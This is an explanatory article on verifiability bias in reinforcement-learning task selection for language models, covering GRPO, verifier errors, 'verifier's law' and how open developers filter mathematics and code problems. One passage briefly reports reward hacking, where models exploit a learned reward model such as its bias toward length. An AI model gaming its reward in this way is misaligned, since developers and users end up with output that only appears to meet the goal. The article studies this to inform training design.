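# Verifiability bias in selecting reinforcement-learning tasks for language models

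## What is verifiability bias in choosing training tasks?

Verifiability bias is the gap between the tasks people want a language model to do and the tasks developers train it on, to the extent that the gap comes from keeping only tasks whose results a program can check. It arises during reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. Developers first train a network to predict text from web pages and books (pretraining), then usually train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and developers strengthen whatever led to success, which requires some way of telling success from failure.

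Suppose a competition problem is to count the ways non-crossing diagonals can cut a regular heptagon into triangles. A short program can pick out the model's final answer and compare it with the correct one, 42, so developers can include the problem in their training suite, the collection of tasks and checking programs they use for reinforcement learning. It is harder to check a response to "prove that a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca for all real numbers a, b and c", because many different proofs are correct, a wrong one can look much like a right one, and there is no number to compare. "Advise this patient on whether to start a blood-pressure drug" is even harder to check, because competent doctors may disagree and the outcome may take years to appear. People commonly want models to do both kinds of task, but developers usually leave them out of the suite. DeepSeek, for example, left proofs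 out of the mathematics it used for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) because their correctness is difficult to determine.

### The training loop

A verifier is the program, or sometimes the second model, that decides whether an output is correct. A rule-based verifier compares answers or runs tests; a model-based verifier judges whether an answer matches a reference. Training on the heptagon problem goes like this:

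1. The training system draws the problem from the suite and gives it to the model.
2. The model makes several separate attempts, or rollouts. Sampling has a random element, so some may end in 42 and others in 35 or 48.
3. The verifier scores each rollout.
4. An optimization algorithm changes the model's weights so that the text of the better-scoring rollouts becomes more probable and the text of the worse-scoring ones less so.

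The updated model then attempts the next batch. It learns only from its own attempts and their scores, without worked solutions. In *Magistral* (2025), the French developer Mistral describes running these jobs simultaneously on three sets of workers: generators that produce rollouts, verifiers that score them and trainers that update the weights. DeepSeek's main experiment used 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored attempts.

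Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the version of this loop in which the score comes from a verifier. In its plainest form, for a task x and a rollout y,

r(x, y) = 1 if the final answer in y matches the reference answer for x, and 0 otherwise.

For programming tasks, the reward depends on passing a set of tests instead of matching an answer. Real systems add small terms to the reward, but correctness still makes up most of it. Mistral, for example, gives 0.1 for following the required format and a further 0.9 for a correct answer.

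The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model, a network that predicts those preferences and can then score a whole response without any reference answer. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, put the two methods side by side. RLHF maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward model's score, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a reference copy of it. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets how much the drift costs. RLVR puts the match-or-no-match reward in the place of r. (Some developers, Mistral among them, drop the drift penalty.) The change looks minor on paper, but it decides which tasks are eligible. RLHF can use any prompt that the reward model covers, including open-ended conversation, whereas RLVR needs prompts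 that arrive with an answer or a test.

The name RLVR dates from November 2024, when Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model in the RLHF objective with a verification function in *Tülu 3*. They described the method as a simpler form of earlier work that bootstrapped reasoning from a model's own solutions or trained on feedback from running code. They used roughly 30,000 prompts, which covered school and competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. RLVR was the final training stage and raised the average score of their 8-billion-parameter model modestly, from 64.4 to 64.8, with most of the benefit on the targeted skills.

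DeepSeek made RLVR widely known in January 2025 by applying it directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. By December, the researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of building language models (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### What eight rollouts can teach

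A score of 1 means little until the algorithm knows what to compare it with. Solving a problem that the model always solves should change nothing, while solving one that it almost never solves should change a good deal. The usual algorithm before 2024, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trained a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, replaced that network with the average score of a group of rollouts on the same question. They called the method group relative policy optimization (GRPO). They first used it with a learned reward model, and DeepSeek later paired it with rule-based verifiers. Each rollout i receives an advantage

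A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and every token of that rollout gets the same value. A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. With eight rollouts and rewards of 0 or 1, the arithmetic is short:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
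|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

(The standard deviation here divides by 8. Some software divides by 7, which lowers 2.65 to about 2.47 but doesn't change the pattern.) A single correct answer gets a strong push, but the total push, measured as the sum of the sizes of all eight advantages, is largest when four answers are correct, at 8, compared with 5.3 when one or seven are correct. When none or all are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, however many tokens it generated.

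Such empty groups are common when a task is very hard or very easy for the model. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, all eight rollouts will fail in 92% of cases, and if it solves a task 99% of the time, all eight will succeed just as often. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that, at a pass rate of p, the expected number of rollouts needed to get at least one success and one failure is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is 3 at a pass rate of 50% and about 100 at 1%. Developers therefore routinely discard tasks that the model always or never solves, as *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) notes in its review of practice. The right difficulty also changes during training. In the training run behind *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, the number of prompts that the model answered correctly every time kept growing, so a fixed set of tasks gave the model less and less to learn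 from.

### A notation for the bias

A task thus has to pass two tests before it can teach a model anything in this loop: a verifier must be able to score it, and the model must sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Let p(x) be the distribution of tasks that people want done. Let v(x) be 1 if a task is verifiable, meaning that a verifier can score it automatically, cheaply and with few errors, and 0 if it is not. Let d(x) be 1 if its difficulty suits the current model and 0 otherwise. The training suite then has the distribution

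q(x) ∝ p(x) · v(x) · d(x).

Verifiability bias is the part of the difference between q and p that v causes. This notation is explanatory and is not a result from a paper.

Suppose 10% of requests are mathematics problems, 30% are programming and 60% are writing and advice. Every mathematics problem has a checkable answer, half the programming requests have usable tests, and none of the writing and advice requests have either. Of the checkable tasks, one fifth of the mathematics and two fifths of the programming are suitably difficult. Multiplying each category's share of requests by its checkable fraction and its suitably difficult fraction gives 0.02 for mathematics, 0.06 for programming and 0 for writing and advice. Rescaling these to add up to one gives a suite that is 25% mathematics and 75% programming, with no writing or advice, although those were 60% of requests.

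The zero matters more than the other two figures. A developer who thinks mathematics has too small a share can sample it more often, but no reweighting can restore a kind of task whose share is exactly zero. The difficulty factor d also depends on the verifier, because computing a task's pass rate requires some way of deciding which attempts passed. So d can only be applied to tasks that v has not already excluded.

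Actual practice is less systematic than the notation implies. Developers start with contest archives, exam questions and code repositories rather than filtering a survey of what people want, so a real suite also reflects which problems people had already written down with answers. A task's v also changes when someone builds a better verifier.

### Omitted tasks, unscored qualities and verifier errors

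The formula describes which tasks are selected for training. It does not describe how well the reward represents a selected task, so it helps to distinguish three gaps.

Tasks for which v(x) = 0 in the formula never appear in training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* that training of the DeepSeek kind does not naturally extend to fields such as healthcare, law, engineering and business. This is true of the work done in those fields, but their subject matter can still be included, because the filter removes forms of task more than it removes subjects. DeepSeek's suite contained 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, nearly half of them on chemistry and about 7% on other topics such as health and medicine. A model can therefore practise answering multiple-choice questions about a drug thousands of times without ever practising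 a conversation with someone who might take it.

Even the tasks that are selected have qualities that the reward doesn't score. A reward for the final answer doesn't measure whether the reasoning was sound, whether a reader could follow it, or whether it was in one language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RLVR alone, wrote solutions that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Mistral saw its model mix English, Chinese and Russian words in early runs. Both companies added a reward for keeping to one language, in effect a small new verifier for a quality the original one didn't check. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but kept it because people preferred the more readable output.

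Programming has the same problem in a less visible form. A correct program must pass the available tests, but a program that passes them may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the general point that a failed check is evidence of an error, while a pass shows only that the checks detected none. The importance of this problem varies by domain. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons, rates the distance between check and goal as low for mathematics with exact answers, medium for question answering scored by word overlap, and high for rewards on how a model conducts a search. These ratings are practitioners' judgements, not measurements, but the order is plausible because the distance is small where the final answer is nearly all anyone wanted.

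Verifier errors are a different problem, in which the verifier misjudges what it is meant to check. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, when each has it with probability 1/5. The reference answer is 448/15625, and an exact-match checker rejected a model's answer of 0.028672, which is the same number. Rule-based verifiers depend on hand-written equivalence rules, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as a pair that such rules struggle to match.

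Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In the islands study, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 of 500 answers to competition problems and wrongly accepted none. A language model acting as judge on the same benchmark wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a wider synthesis, reports that rule-based checkers have a precision of 0.99 or more on mathematics, meaning that nearly all the answers they accept are correct. Their average recall, the share of correct answers they accept, is 0.86 to 0.93. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58.

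*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) explains that a false rejection penalizes the model for behaviour that deserved a reward, and a false acceptance rewards it for being wrong. Under GRPO, the penalty for a false rejection can be large. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct, but one gives its answer as a decimal and the checker rejects it. Correct grading would have given every rollout an advantage of zero, so the model would have learned nothing from the group. Instead, the decimal answer receives an advantage of −2.65, and the model learns to avoid writing answers as decimals. If the reference answer is wrong, every correct rollout fails, and the difficulty filter may discard a good problem as unsolvable.

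Errors in checking also lead to omissions from the suite. A checker that rejects around half of all correct science answers gives developers a good reason to leave such questions out or recast them as multiple choice.

### Exclusion from the suite and lack of ability

q(x) does not cover everything a model can do. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining on an enormous amount of text (14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's base model), including a great deal that no verifier could score. Models also learn from imitation and from RLHF, which many developers run alongside RLVR.

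DeepSeek's results show how much sources other than verifiers can contribute to training. No stage had a verifier for writing or advice, yet the model became far better at both. R1-Zero scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares responses to open-ended requests by win rate. An intermediate version scored 62.1 after further rounds of training that included imitation of both reasoning and non-reasoning examples. The finished R1 scored 87.6 after a last round of reinforcement learning, which added reward models for general requests in its final 400 steps.

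Skills can also carry over from tasks in the suite to tasks outside it. Yin and colleagues trained a small model by RLVR on competition mathematics alone, and its AlpacaEval score rose from 4.3 to 29.9, though training on the same number of chat prompts scored by a reward model raised it to 61.2. If the suite lacks a kind of task, that is therefore a reason to test the model on it, and the model may well have the ability.

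## Why do developers prefer tasks that can be checked automatically?

Developers prefer tasks that can be checked automatically partly because training produces too many attempts for people to score. A person who spent one minute on each of the 5.3 million attempts in the main experiment of *DeepSeek-R1* would need about 44 years of full-time work, whereas programs can compare answers and run tests while training continues. Some researchers have built on this to propose a broader theory that how easily a program can check a task largely determines how good AI will become at it.

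### Verifier's law

Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, can take a long time to solve but only moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is good for people in general would take years.

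Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds a prediction, that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties, which apply as follows to a sudoku, a pull request (a proposed change to a shared code base) and a diet recommendation:

| Property | Sudoku | Pull request | Diet recommendation |
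|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Partly: people agree on whether a bug is gone, less on whether the fix is well designed | Partly: people agree that health matters, less on how to weigh it against cost or pleasure |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes | Sometimes: tests can take seconds or hours | No |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes, if each attempt has its own copy of the software | Barely: each diet needs its own group of people |
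| Low noise: the check tracks quality closely | Yes | Partly: tests miss faults | Poorly: people stray from diets, and their health changes for other reasons |
| Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions | Only with an added rule | Roughly, by the share of tests that pass | Yes: weight and blood pressure vary by degrees |

Unlike in the other rows, the diet does best and the sudoku worst in the last row, continuous reward. This property matters in training because GRPO learns from differences in score between attempts, and eight wrong sudoku grids all score zero. A developer could instead count how many of the 27 rows, columns and boxes are valid, which would rank the failures. But a grid that overwrites a printed clue can satisfy all 27 and still be wrong. Wei accepts that most benchmarks lack a continuous reward and suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples. The average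 tracks a model's progress, but it doesn't distinguish between failed attempts at the same problem.

Wei explains the law by arguing that a network learns most when it can take many update steps, each with a lot of signal. Fast and scalable checks allow more steps, while low noise and continuous rewards give each step more signal. This is a sensible account of what makes training efficient. The word "proportional" is less precise, because Wei gives no unit for verifiability and no rule for weighing the five properties.

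### Preparing the check in advance

Verifiability also depends on what someone has prepared beforehand. An answer key lets a grader check a competition answer with a single comparison, when it may otherwise mean solving the problem again. Wei makes the same point about code, which is tedious to check by reading, though thorough tests written in advance can check any number of submissions. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones will confirm many answers, but others will still need looking up.

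DeepSeek created tests for 7,655 programming problems from two contest sites that don't publish their own. It had an earlier model write programs that generated candidate tests. It then used known correct solutions to find and remove invalid tests, and selected from the rest tests that known incorrect solutions failed. The method was practical because correct and incorrect submissions to the same problems already existed.

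A developer needs to obtain an answer key only once and can then use it to check every later attempt. If the task is to find out whether a diet is good for people, an accurate answer key would require the results of a trial. A developer could instead write one from current medical guidelines, but it would reward agreement with the guidelines rather than discovering the diet's actual effects.

### Tasks a model can practise

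Karpathy makes a similar argument from the history of automation in *Verifiability* (2025). He argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify its steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. For neural networks, the best predictor is whether a system can practise the task. Practice requires an environment that is resettable, so the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each one.

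Wei's list doesn't include resettability. A model can restart a mathematics problem from the same point, but it can't restart a negotiation with a real client, because the client remembers the last attempt. Even if the final price gave a fast and exact score, the model couldn't practise on that client a thousand times. Karpathy's three conditions don't mention noise, so a test suite that misses most faults would meet them all.

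According to Karpathy, models can improve at tasks that fail the conditions for verifiability only by generalizing from other training or by "weaker means like imitation". His account omits the reward models used in RLHF.

### Why developers limit learned reward models

A reward model can score almost any text automatically, quickly and in bulk, but its scores are noisy, and heavy training against it makes the problem worse. It learns from a limited sample of responses (66,000 pairs for DeepSeek's helpfulness model) and will overrate some features of them. If it slightly overrates long answers, reinforcement learning makes long answers more common, the language model drifts away from the kind of response the reward model learned from, and the scores become even less trustworthy. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the task was meant to require.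 DeepSeek tried to prevent this length bias by keeping the preferred and rejected responses in its data at comparable lengths.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, it had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek did use reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to hacking. This limited training time more than the number of prompts, since general requests supplied 66,000 prompts, more than mathematics and code combined.

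DeepSeek was more willing to use model judges outside reinforcement learning. When it collected worked solutions for a later round of imitation training, it included some questions that its rules couldn't grade and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the answers with references. A judge that filters examples once will make mistakes, but the model in training can't adapt to them over thousands of steps. DeepSeek calls scaling pure reinforcement learning an open challenge for tasks such as writing, where a dependable reward is hard to build.

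### Training tasks modelled on benchmarks

Developers may also choose tasks for a reason unrelated to how reward works. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, discussed why models do so well on evaluations while their economic impact lags behind. Sutskever described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first.

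Sutskever suggested that the choice of training tasks might explain why models do better on evaluations than in practical use. Pretraining uses all the available text, so developers have little to choose, but in reinforcement learning they must decide which tasks to build. They want good evaluation results when they release a model, so they inadvertently take inspiration from the evaluations. If models also generalize poorly, their scores will rise faster than their usefulness. Sutskever compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but whose later career is worse than that of a talented classmate who practised for 100. He offered this as a possible explanation, based partly on what he had heard about other companies.

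DeepSeek's training and evaluation overlapped in one respect. To label the pairs for its helpfulness reward model, the company prompted DeepSeek-V3 using the format of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests. DeepSeek's Arena-Hard score then rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the round of training that used the reward model. Reusing an established judging prompt is a reasonable shortcut, and the rise doesn't prove that DeepSeek was aiming at the benchmark. But some of the gain may reflect the model learning to write answers that are rated highly under that prompt.

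Arena-Hard relies on a model as judge, which makes it an exception. Wei observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have his first four properties, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. When developers take training ideas from benchmarks, they therefore apply the verifiability filter a second time. In the notation for the training suite, this adds a factor:

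q(x) ∝ p(x) · v(x) · d(x) · e(x),

where e(x) is larger the more a task resembles an evaluation the developer wants to do well on. The new factor reduces the share of tasks that a program could check but that nobody has turned into a well-known benchmark. If someone built a good verifier for meeting summaries, for example, v would rise, but developers might still leave the task out. Reliance on checkable benchmarks also makes the gap harder to notice, because a developer who looks only at those scores gets no warning that a model's advice or writing has fallen behind.

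### Does verifiability explain uneven ability?

Wei predicts a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI much stronger at verifiable tasks. Models are uneven, but that alone doesn't show that verifiability is the cause. Part of his evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This pattern could appear even if verifiability made no difference. If 95 of 100 popular benchmarks were easy to verify and AI had solved 80% of each kind, 76 of the 80 solved benchmarks would be easy to verify. Testing his claim would require a fair number of hard-to-verify benchmarks, and few of those become popular.

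Verifiability also tends to come with other advantages. Besides tests, programming has huge public archives of code, customers who pay well, and laboratories full of programmers who notice a model's mistakes. These advantages reinforce one another. Archives provide both pretraining text and ready-made tests, customers' money funds new tests, and laboratories have reason to spend most where reinforcement learning already works. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments, and quotes the researcher Beren Millidge's point that benchmark gains reflect billions of dollars as well as scale and research ideas.

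Karpathy has since widened his account. In a talk transcript published in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) attributes the pattern to "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care'". He says laboratories build more environments where the economic value is higher and probably leave out many verifiable tasks that are worth less. In a post on X, Karpathy (2026) added that revenue and market size determine what the leading laboratories put into their reinforcement-learning data, though he was "Still not 100% satisfied" with the explanation. A summary of the talk gives a formula that multiplies verifiability by training attention, data coverage and economic value, but Karpathy says an AI model wrote that summary.

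A model can do badly at a task that is easy to check if developers gave the task little attention in training. Chess was just as verifiable before GPT-4 as after it, yet GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. Karpathy attributes this to someone at OpenAI adding a large amount of chess data to pretraining. He also said in April 2026 that leading models, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, may still recommend walking, even though the answer is easy to mark because the car has to get there too.

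DeepSeek's experience with software engineering supports the law. Repairing real software is presumably worth more to customers than winning programming contests, and DeepSeek's data included 8,000 bug-fixing problems with tests. But evaluations took so long that DeepSeek made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for these tasks, and it reported no huge improvement over DeepSeek-V3 on software-engineering benchmarks. Slow checks can therefore delay progress on a valuable task. DeepSeek planned to run evaluations in parallel with training, and by December 2025 Karpathy could no longer remember when he had last corrected a coding agent.

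A model can also improve at a task without a rule-based check. Yin and colleagues, for example, improved a model's open-ended chat by training it on a reward model's scores. A cleaner test of the law would hold the task, data and budget fixed and vary only the quality of the verifier.

Karpathy now says that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that even for writing a developer could use a council of model judges. On this reading, the law describes how much it costs to train on a task, and commercial demand helps determine whether a developer spends the money. For example, Karpathy complains that models write code that works but is bloated and copy-pasted. He suspects that their training doesn't reward elegance, or rewards it poorly, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to adding a better reward.

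## Which rules decide what mathematics and code problems are trained on?

Developers usually assemble mathematics and code suites by downloading large archives of exam, contest and forum problems and discarding those that their verifier can't score, those whose stored answer looks wrong, and those that are too easy or too hard for the model. Several developers of open models have published their rules, which show how the verifiability and difficulty factors in the formula for a training suite work in practice.

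In *BIG-MATH* (2025), Albalak, Phung and colleagues reduced 643,374 mathematics problems to 204,112 and then added 47,010 rewritten ones. They wanted each problem to have a single closed-form answer, such as a number or a formula, that a program could check and a model couldn't easily guess. Their starting pool included 276,554 problems from Chinese school exams, 150,563 olympiad problems and 153,314 machine-written word problems at primary-school level. The rest came from American contests, a problem-solving forum and several smaller datasets.

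### Source cleaning and answer extraction

Problems copied from the web often carry stray text or lack something a solver needs. Albalak and colleagues deleted author credits and point values, and dropped two problems whose stored "solution" was a notice that no solution existed. They also dropped 625 problems, 13% of one contest set, that contained code in Asymptote, a language for drawing figures, because they assumed a model would need to see the picture. Some of those problems were probably solvable from the text and the coordinates in the code. The team later removed every problem containing a hyperlink, but acknowledged that some links only pointed to the problem's source.

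Most of the pool came from NuminaMath, a collection that had worked solutions but no separate list of answers. Albalak and colleagues extracted the answers by searching each solution for \boxed{}, the typesetting command that mathematicians often put around a final result. They kept a problem only if its solution contained exactly one box, because the verifier needs an answer to compare with the model's, and a simple program can't identify the final answer when there is more than one box.

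This rule depends on how the solution is formatted, so it removes a problem whose solution ends "so the answer is 12" if the 12 isn't in a box, even though the answer is easy to check. It probably also removed many proofs before the proof filter ran, so that filter's count leaves them out, since a proof rarely has a final result to box. After this kind of cleaning, 463,426 problems remained. Only 627 of the roughly 180,000 removed problems came from the two contest collections outside NuminaMath, so nearly all the rest must have been removed by the one-box rule or as near-duplicates.

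In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a suite of problems from a later version of NuminaMath. They extracted each answer again from the written solution and kept the problem only if the extracted answer matched the one listed in the dataset. This check catches copying mistakes but not errors in the solution itself.

### Filters on the form of the question

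Of the 463,426 problems, 233,907 (about half) matched at least one of the six filters below. The rows add up to more than that because many problems matched more than one filter.

| Filter | Problems matched | Source with the most matches |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 117,018 | Chinese school exams (96,804) |
| Several parts | 87,984 | Chinese school exams (38,625) |
| Proof | 40,509 | Olympiads (30,357) |
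| Near-duplicate | 27,952 | Machine-written word problems (8,286) |
| Yes or no | 5,375 | Olympiads (4,615) |
| True or false | 949 | Chinese school exams (420) |

Problems that matched a filter weren't always removed. In the MATH dataset, for example, 9,714 of 12,000 problems matched a filter, yet 9,257 are in the finished suite. Most of the matches were near-duplicates, and the pipeline presumably kept one copy of each problem.

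Multiple-choice questions were the largest group removed, even though they are the easiest to mark, because models can guess the answers. If a model can't solve a problem with four options and picks one at random in each of eight rollouts, there is a 90% chance that some picks will be right and others wrong. If two are right, GRPO gives each an advantage of +1.73 and strengthens whatever reasoning came before the guess. The pass rate of about 25% would also make the problem look suitably difficult. A numerical answer such as 841 is much harder to guess.

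Developers differ in how strictly they exclude multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek trained on multiple-choice science questions, and *SRPO* (2025), a training method from the Chinese company Kuaishou, gives 0.2 points to a response that selects only one of several correct options. Developers with plenty of open-ended mathematics problems can be stricter than those who need science questions and have few in any other form.

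Questions with several parts are hard to score because a model may get only some of them right. For example, an exam question may ask for a function's maximum and then for the range of a parameter, and the model may answer only one correctly. Albalak and colleagues regarded partial credit as an open research question and left these problems for a future version. Excluding them removes much of the practice a model could get in using one result to reach the next, which school exams often do to build a longer argument.

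They searched for most of these formats using both text patterns and Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta. For multiple choice, they used patterns to find A, B, C and D in order, after deleting phrases such as "rectangle ABCD" that would match by mistake. To refine the language model's instructions, they inspected 100 problems it had flagged and 100 it had passed, added the difficult mistakes to the instructions, and repeated this until the model caught more than 98% of the unwanted problems.

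A filter tuned to miss almost nothing will also remove some good problems. Among the machine-written word problems, the text patterns flagged 14,000 more as multi-part than the language model did, which suggests that many of the problems flagged by the patterns had only one question. Albalak and colleagues say they deliberately made the filters stricter than necessary, and recommend looking for problems to recover where the two methods disagree.

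### Rewriting multiple-choice questions

Albalak and colleagues recovered some of the multiple-choice problems by turning them into open questions. Llama-3.1-405B identified the key facts in each question and planned what form the new answer should take. It then rewrote the question without its options, evaluated whether the rewrite had changed or lost any information, and made a final check. This produced 88,983 rewritten problems.

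The researchers then had Llama-3.1-8B attempt each rewritten problem eight times and the 405-billion-parameter model attempt it three times. They kept a problem if either model solved it at least once, unless the smaller one solved it every time. After a last pass through the general filters, 47,010 problems remained, or 40% of the original multiple-choice group. The rewriting mattered most for a set of American contest problems. Only 78 of those 4,070 problems had survived the filters, and rewriting recovered another 1,878.

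Some multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options. He et al. found "Which of the following numbers is equal to 33 million?" in a public training set without any numbers to choose from. The question probably lost its options when someone converted it to an open question or when a program copied it from a web page.

Even with the rewritten problems, the Big-Math filters changed the mix considerably. Machine-written word problems rose from 24% of the starting pool to 33% of the finished suite, while olympiad problems fell from 23% to 17%. This happened because word problems tend to have one short answer, which olympiad problems often lack, and not because anyone decided to include more primary-school arithmetic.

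### Filters on the type of answer

Big-Math's filter removed proofs, three quarters of which were olympiad problems, so it excluded some of the hardest material that people had written. Albalak and colleagues knew of no quick way to check a proof in ordinary language, and translating it into a formal language that a computer can check may introduce new errors. Every other mathematics pipeline discussed here also removed proofs, except DAPO's, which ends up without them by a different method. Developers later returned to proofs, using other kinds of verifier.

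Some pipelines also restrict the form of the final answer. In *MIROMIND-M1*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) removed problems whose reference answer was longer than 20 characters, because small differences in wording or notation can make a rule-based verifier reject a correct response. If the limit counts typesetting commands, notation alone can decide whether a problem is kept. For example, (√5 − 1)/2 passes when written as \frac{\sqrt{5}-1}{2}, which has 20 characters, but fails as \frac{-1+\sqrt{5}}{2}, which has 21. The limit probably also excludes many problems that ask for every function with some property, since their answers often need a phrase such as "for any real constant c".

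The roughly 17,000 problems in DAPO's suite all have integer answers, which excludes proofs and leaves almost no room for disagreement over notation. Contest writers can convert other answers to this format. One problem in Big-Math has a fraction m/n as its solution but asks for m + n, which is 841. The conversion makes checking easier, but it produces a question that nobody would ask outside a contest. It also means that a wrong fraction is marked correct if its numerator and denominator have the right sum.

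### Removing wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer penalizes the model for solving the problem correctly, but rechecking hundreds of thousands of answers by hand is impractical. Developers use other models' attempts as evidence of whether an answer is right. Albalak and colleagues generated 64 solutions to each problem with Llama-3.1-8B, about 30 million in total, and five to eight per problem with Llama-3.1-405B for a smaller set of problems. If any solution reached the reference answer, they treated that answer as plausible.

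This test can err in both directions. A model may match a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote it, or because it saw the problem during pretraining. A correct answer may fail because neither model is good enough to find it. Albalak and colleagues exempted four datasets whose answers came already separated from the solutions, which kept many hard problems from being removed. The 8-billion-parameter model could solve almost no problems in two of these datasets, HARP and Omni-MATH.

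Other developers require more agreement. For *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each mathematics problem up to eight times and kept the problem only if the majority answer matched the reference. When people inspected problems that R1 never solved, they often found ambiguous wording or mistakes from text-recognition software. For *Magistral*, Mistral dropped a problem when most of 16 attempts gave the same answer and it differed from the reference.

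Suppose the reference answer to a problem is 15, and nine of 16 attempts give 12 while two give 15. Big-Math's test keeps the problem because it requires only one match, while Mistral's rule removes it. Mistral reasons that a strong model rarely converges on the same wrong answer by chance. But most attempts can also share a misconception, such as forgetting to count an empty set, and the rule can't distinguish this from a mistaken answer key. Training on the removed problem might have corrected the misconception.

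A match with the reference answer also doesn't show that the problem is sound. He and colleagues asked people to read a few hundred problems that had already passed a check based on 16 attempts. One consisted only of the words "Five spherical surfaces can divide space int parts", with no question. The model had still produced the reference answer at least once, perhaps because it had seen something similar in training or because the answer was easy to guess. The researchers then had two language models vote 16 times each on every problem and kept those with at least nine favourable votes out of 32, which removed between 1,000 and 2,000 problems.

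### Filters on difficulty

Difficulty filtering can remove far more problems than format rules do. Mistral started with 699,000 mathematics problems and removed 28% of them, leaving 501,000, by dropping incomplete, multi-part and proof problems and those whose answers its rules couldn't check. It rewrote multiple-choice questions instead of dropping them. Difficulty filtering then removed 92% of the remaining problems, leaving 38,000, although that stage also included the rule about majority answers.

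Mistral graded the problems in two passes:

1. An existing model, Mistral Large 2, attempted each problem 16 times. Mistral removed problems that it never solved or solved too often, and used the rest to train a 24-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. This second model's only job was to grade problems.
2. The new model attempted the whole original set again, 16 times per problem. Mistral removed the easiest problems and those that were still unsolved, and then applied the rule about majority answers.

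Mistral argues that with only the first pass, it would have lost many hard but solvable problems, because the weaker model would have failed them every time. The second pass could recover them only because the first had produced enough usable problems to train a better grader.

Every pass rate in this process comes from a verifier, because sixteen attempts at each of 501,000 problems make about 8 million attempts, too many for people to mark. The results therefore depend on which verifier the developer uses. He et al. tried several rule-based verifiers on the same attempts and concluded that two of them accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones than the verifier they chose.

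Their own figures suggest that some "unsolvable" problems weren't simply hard. They removed problems that a model solved in all of its attempts or in none, using 16 attempts for mathematics and eight for code:

| Model | Subject | Never solved | Always solved | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Mathematics | 21.4% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | Code | 28% | 24% | 48% |
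| 32 billion parameters | Mathematics | 20.7% | 42.0% | 37.3% |
| 32 billion parameters | Code | 17.1% | 45.4% | 37.6% |

The larger model solved many more of the mathematics problems on every attempt, but the share it never solved was almost the same as the smaller model's. A much stronger model should have solved more of those problems if they were only difficult. Many may have had wrong reference answers or answers that the verifier couldn't match. The never-solved share fell substantially with the larger model on code problems, where the researchers had run known solutions against the tests.

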